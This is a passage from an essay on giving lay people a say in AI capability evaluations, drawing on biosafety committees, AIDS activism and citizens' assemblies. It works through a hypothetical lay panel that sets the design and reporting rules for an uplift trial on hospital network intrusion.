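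A related body, the research ethics board, includes lay members in its reviews of studies on people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found that most lay members concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for everything else. Scientists may also dominate the discussion.

Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for Community Representatives* (2023) offers a partial remedy. It advises lay members of biosafety committees not to "get lost in the science" and to look for signs that people take safety seriously. They can ask a researcher to walk them through the experiment step by step, ask whether the laboratory records "near spills" as well as spills, and notice whether anyone else on the committee is asking hard questions. This is good advice for judging a laboratory's habits, but it wouldn't help much in a dispute about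 which harm to measure.

The trial that tested whether AI helped amateurs with virology took place in a Cambridge laboratory, where participants assembled pieces of DNA. The city requires anyone who does recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee, so a committee that included community members probably had authority over the work. Such a committee could ask about gloves and waste, but it had no reason to ask whether the trial was large enough to detect a doubling of amateurs' success.

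The NIH now requires institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). This will make it easier to find committees that hardly meet. A draft policy in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would keep the two outside members, give them votes and extend the committees' work to other biological hazards. But institutions would still choose the outside members who are supposed to question them.

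In medicine, researchers can also take a study to a community advisory board. Brockman, Balls-Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Researchers' experiences working with community advisory boards*, asked researchers what difference the Mayo Clinic's three boards had made. Of 34 researchers who had presented a project, 17 agreed to an interview. Seven said a board had influenced the study's design, and one said it had influenced the analysis. Boards suggested, for example, replacing the word "obesity" with "healthy weight", and gave advice on recruitment letters, privacy and languages.

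Those changes may well have helped people join the studies, but none of the examples resemble the AIDS activists' arguments about endpoints and placebos. The researchers were also recalling meetings from about four years earlier, and those who found the boards useful may have been more willing to talk.

Time probably explains part of the difference. A presentation to a Mayo board lasted about half an hour, including 15 to 20 minutes of discussion, while the Cambridge board spent 100 hours on one question. Researchers could also ignore the Mayo boards' advice, whereas AIDS activists had votes on the committees that chose which studies to fund, and the backing of a movement.

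### What governments do with an assembly's advice

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lottery, who usually have weeks or months to study a question. Governments have treated their recommendations very differently. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its 160-member assembly proposed in 2004. The proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66 per cent voted for the change.

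The French climate convention was less successful. Its members made 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on all but three "without filter". Ministers and parliament then dropped or weakened many of them. When members reconvened in 2021, they graded the government's handling of their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of ten. The share of proposals adopted is disputed, partly because people disagree about whether a weakened proposal counts. It is also a crude measure, because it counts minor and important proposals equally.

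British Columbia's assembly had the strongest guarantee of influence because the government promised what it would do with the assembly's answer before knowing it. The question was also narrow enough to put on a ballot paper. An AI evaluator could make a similar promise if it asked an assembly how large a rise in danger a test must detect, since that question is narrow too. If the assembly were instead asked what society should do about AI, its answer would be easier to praise without acting on it.

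### The proposals for a global assembly

In September 2026 the most ambitious proposal came from the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the others go hungry. Every hunter would prefer the stag and settles for the hare only if he expects someone else to leave first.

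Suppose that two countries each gain 4 if both slow down. A country that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it is the better choice when

4p > 3, or p > 3/4

A country that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival slowing down will race, while one that sees an 80 per cent chance will slow down too. A country can therefore stop racing without changing its goals if it becomes more confident that its rival will slow down. For this reason, Landemore and Tang think the race needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible. They doubt that evaluators could be that witness while AI companies hire them and set the thresholds.

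The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, each country does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, and no witness can change that. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the race this way. An assembly also can't verify anything itself, because its members would depend on evaluators to find out whether a company was secretly training a larger model. It could help by setting thresholds that neither companies nor governments had written.

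Cambridge faced a small version of this problem. Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who guided the board's proposals through the council, warned that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws, but these places were not competing for military advantage.

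Landemore set out a faster plan, in three tiers, in an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. First, within months, AI systems would consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what those people want from AI. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could change or replace the draft.

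The fast tier would have to run on the companies' own platforms, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly, so capture by the organisers is a serious worry. Landemore acknowledges that users may not represent humanity, and that AI models can compress the variety of people's moral views when they summarise them. The resulting statement would not be legally binding. She expects it to gain influence "over decades", as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, which is far too slow for an evaluation of next month's model.

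AI companies have already tried smaller exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model. A model trained on their answers was less biased in some respects than the standard one. But Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach would have allowed. These projects were about how models should behave, not how to test them for danger, and the companies were free to ignore the results.

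An assembly also lacks some of a movement's strengths. Park and Thacher, writing for an activist magazine, thought the Cambridge board had done well partly because local scientists and radicals were already challenging Harvard, so the board could hear opposing experts. They argued that without a larger movement, even a good citizens' committee would stay moderate. They wanted more radical conclusions than the board reached, so they had reason to find it timid. But they were right that the board owed its existence to public pressure. An assembly's members usually go home when it ends, whereas AIDS activists kept returning to the same officials for years.

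### Five conditions for influence

The AIDS activists, the residents near chemical plants and Safecast's volunteers worked in very different circumstances. The table compares them with people who might want to influence AI evaluations.

| Condition | AIDS drug trials | Air near chemical plants | Radiation after Fukushima | AI capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers need lay people's cooperation | Yes, trials needed patients | No | Mostly no | Only for trials with human subjects |
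| An identifiable group is affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, such as software maintainers |
| Experts support them | Yes, including government statisticians | Some | Yes | Yes, including some company employees |
| They can make their own measurements | Partly, through community trials | Yes, though Louisiana limits their use | Yes | Mainly with open-weight models |
| A regulator can act | Yes | Yes, but often it did not | Yes | Only to a limited extent |

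Only the AIDS activists clearly met the first condition, and they changed official tests the most. But three cases can't establish that lay people must have something testers can't do without, and Cambridge is a counterexample. Harvard didn't need residents' cooperation to build its laboratory, and the residents had no measurements of their own. The board succeeded because the experts were divided and the council could forbid the research. A public authority willing to use its power can apparently make up for lay people's lack of bargaining power.

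People who want to influence AI evaluations have plenty of expert allies. Their main difficulties are access to closed models and the lack of an authority like the Cambridge council. The most severe dangers also have no identifiable group of victims who could organise.

### What could make developers comply

Uplift trials are the AI evaluations most like drug trials, because evaluators have to recruit people. Volunteers could in principle delay a trial by refusing to join until its designers had consulted the public. But patients joined drug trials because they needed treatment, and they were hard to replace, whereas an evaluator who needs 150 amateurs can pay different ones or use automated tests instead.

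AI companies depend much more on their employees. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Employees could also make a smaller demand, such as a published response to a lay panel's recommendations. They know which tests their company cut short, and a company can't easily replace hundreds of them at once. However, they can't substitute for a lay panel, though they can support one, because they are specialists with a financial interest in the company.

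Individual users have little influence. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, and OpenAI would hardly notice if a few thousand left over the design of a biology test. A hospital group or government department that buys access for all its staff could put a condition in its contract. Software maintainers and the sites that host their work could also demand terms before evaluators let a model near the open internet, especially after what happened in July. But they would only have influence over tests that might reach them, not over how a company tests for biological weapons.

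An insurer could require an AI company to respond to a lay panel before insuring it against claims for harm. This would work only if courts made AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and if the companies couldn't afford to cover those claims themselves. Even then, the insurer would care about the losses it might have to pay for, which could be much smaller than the harm to society.

A law is the most reliable way to give non-experts influence, and it need not let them block a model. A legislature could require an evaluator to involve a lay panel in certain tests, and require the developer to publish a reasoned reply by a fixed date. A regulator would need the power to fine a developer that didn't reply, or to delay a release. Lawmakers could add a panel to any of the three proposals in the US Congress without designing a new system.

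### One evaluation from recruitment to reply

Suppose a government institute plans to test whether a new AI model helps amateurs break into hospital networks. A national audit office, which neither builds nor tests AI, recruits a panel of 14. It writes to 5,000 people at random, and 300 volunteer. The office picks ten of the 14 members from these volunteers by lottery, so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The panel may still differ from the population in other ways, because the 6 per cent who volunteered may trust the government more, or like technology more, than those who didn't.

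The other four seats go to people with a particular stake in the test. Patients' groups choose two members, hospital computer staff choose one, and software maintainers choose one. Nobody on the panel may own shares in an AI company. As in Cambridge, someone with a conflict of interest can help the panel but can't vote.

The panel meets for 40 hours over ten weeks, before the institute receives the model. It hires two advisers who disagree about how dangerous such models are, and the institute can't veto them. Staff send out documents and a short glossary a week ahead. Members ask the staff to go through the whole test step by step and to describe anything that went wrong, or nearly did, in earlier tests.

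The institute expects 10 per cent of amateurs to succeed with the internet alone. It proposes 62 people in each group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the model triples that rate. The panel asks what happens if the model only doubles the rate, and the institute's statistician explains that the trial would miss the increase about two times in three. Members decide that a doubling would be intolerable when hospitals are the target, so the institute must recruit 199 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one.

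The panel makes three other binding decisions. The test must not connect to any real network, and staff must end it if the model contacts an outsider. If the results can't rule out a rise of ten percentage points, the institute must report that the model may have crossed the limit. The panel also advises the institute to give the comparison group last year's free chatbot. The institute rejects that advice in a reply published before the test begins. It says it can't afford the third group it would then need to measure the effect of the internet alone.

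Paying the panel adds fairly little to the cost of paying the test's participants. At $25 an hour, the panel's pay comes to $14,000, while pay for the 398 participants comes to about $159,000 if each spends two eight-hour days on the test. Recruitment, advisers and staff would add to the panel's cost, but the bigger trial it asked for is the largest expense.

The developer then gives the institute ten working days with the model, which is enough because the institute has already recruited the participants and built the practice network. In the comparison group, 20 of 199 people break in (10 per cent), compared with 32 of 199 in the group using the AI model (16 per cent). The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 13 percentage points. Luck could therefore explain the difference, but the trial hasn't ruled out the ten-point rise that the panel called intolerable.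 The institute reports that the model may have crossed the limit, rather than reporting "no significant effect" as an evaluator might.

Two panel members with security clearance compare the report with the original plan and check what the institute left out. The developer has two weeks to publish its reply. It could add safeguards, pay for a larger trial, or release the model anyway and explain why it thinks the panel's limit was wrong. A regulator could reject that explanation if the law gave it power over releases. Otherwise, the developer still decides whether to release the model, but the panel has changed the test and made the developer defend its decision in public.

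This arrangement could keep up with new models only if one panel's decisions applied to several tests. The institute could use the same limit and stopping rules for a year, then recruit a new panel to review them. If a developer released a model the rules didn't fit, the institute could test it immediately and justify its choices to the panel afterwards. It would have to use that exception rarely, so that the panel didn't end up routinely approving tests after they had been run.

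### Signs that a panel has become a formality

The older bodies show many ways this can go wrong. The organisation running the test picks the members, and the "community" seats gradually go to retired specialists. Documents arrive the night before a meeting. Lay members spend their half-hour on the wording of the consent form, after someone else has decided which outcome the trial will measure. The minutes are unavailable, or they record approvals but no objections.

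The institute's published replies are the easiest place to check whether the panel has real influence. If the institute accepts every suggestion about wording and rejects every one that would cost money or delay a release, it is using the panel for advice on presentation. It's also a bad sign if the institute thanks members for their "valuable input" without naming a change, or if the same question comes up at three meetings in a row. The Cambridge Public Health Department recommends starting each meeting with the questions from the last one, which would at least make unanswered questions hard to hide.

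A panel may be useful even if it changes nothing. Boston's city council can review the highest-risk research at Boston University's high-security laboratories, but by 2022 it had never used that power. The university may have prepared its proposals more carefully because the council could review them, or the council may not have been paying attention. The audit office could check whether a panel is paying attention by occasionally giving it an old test plan with a known flaw, such as a trial too small to detect the harm being tested for, and seeing whether anyone objects.
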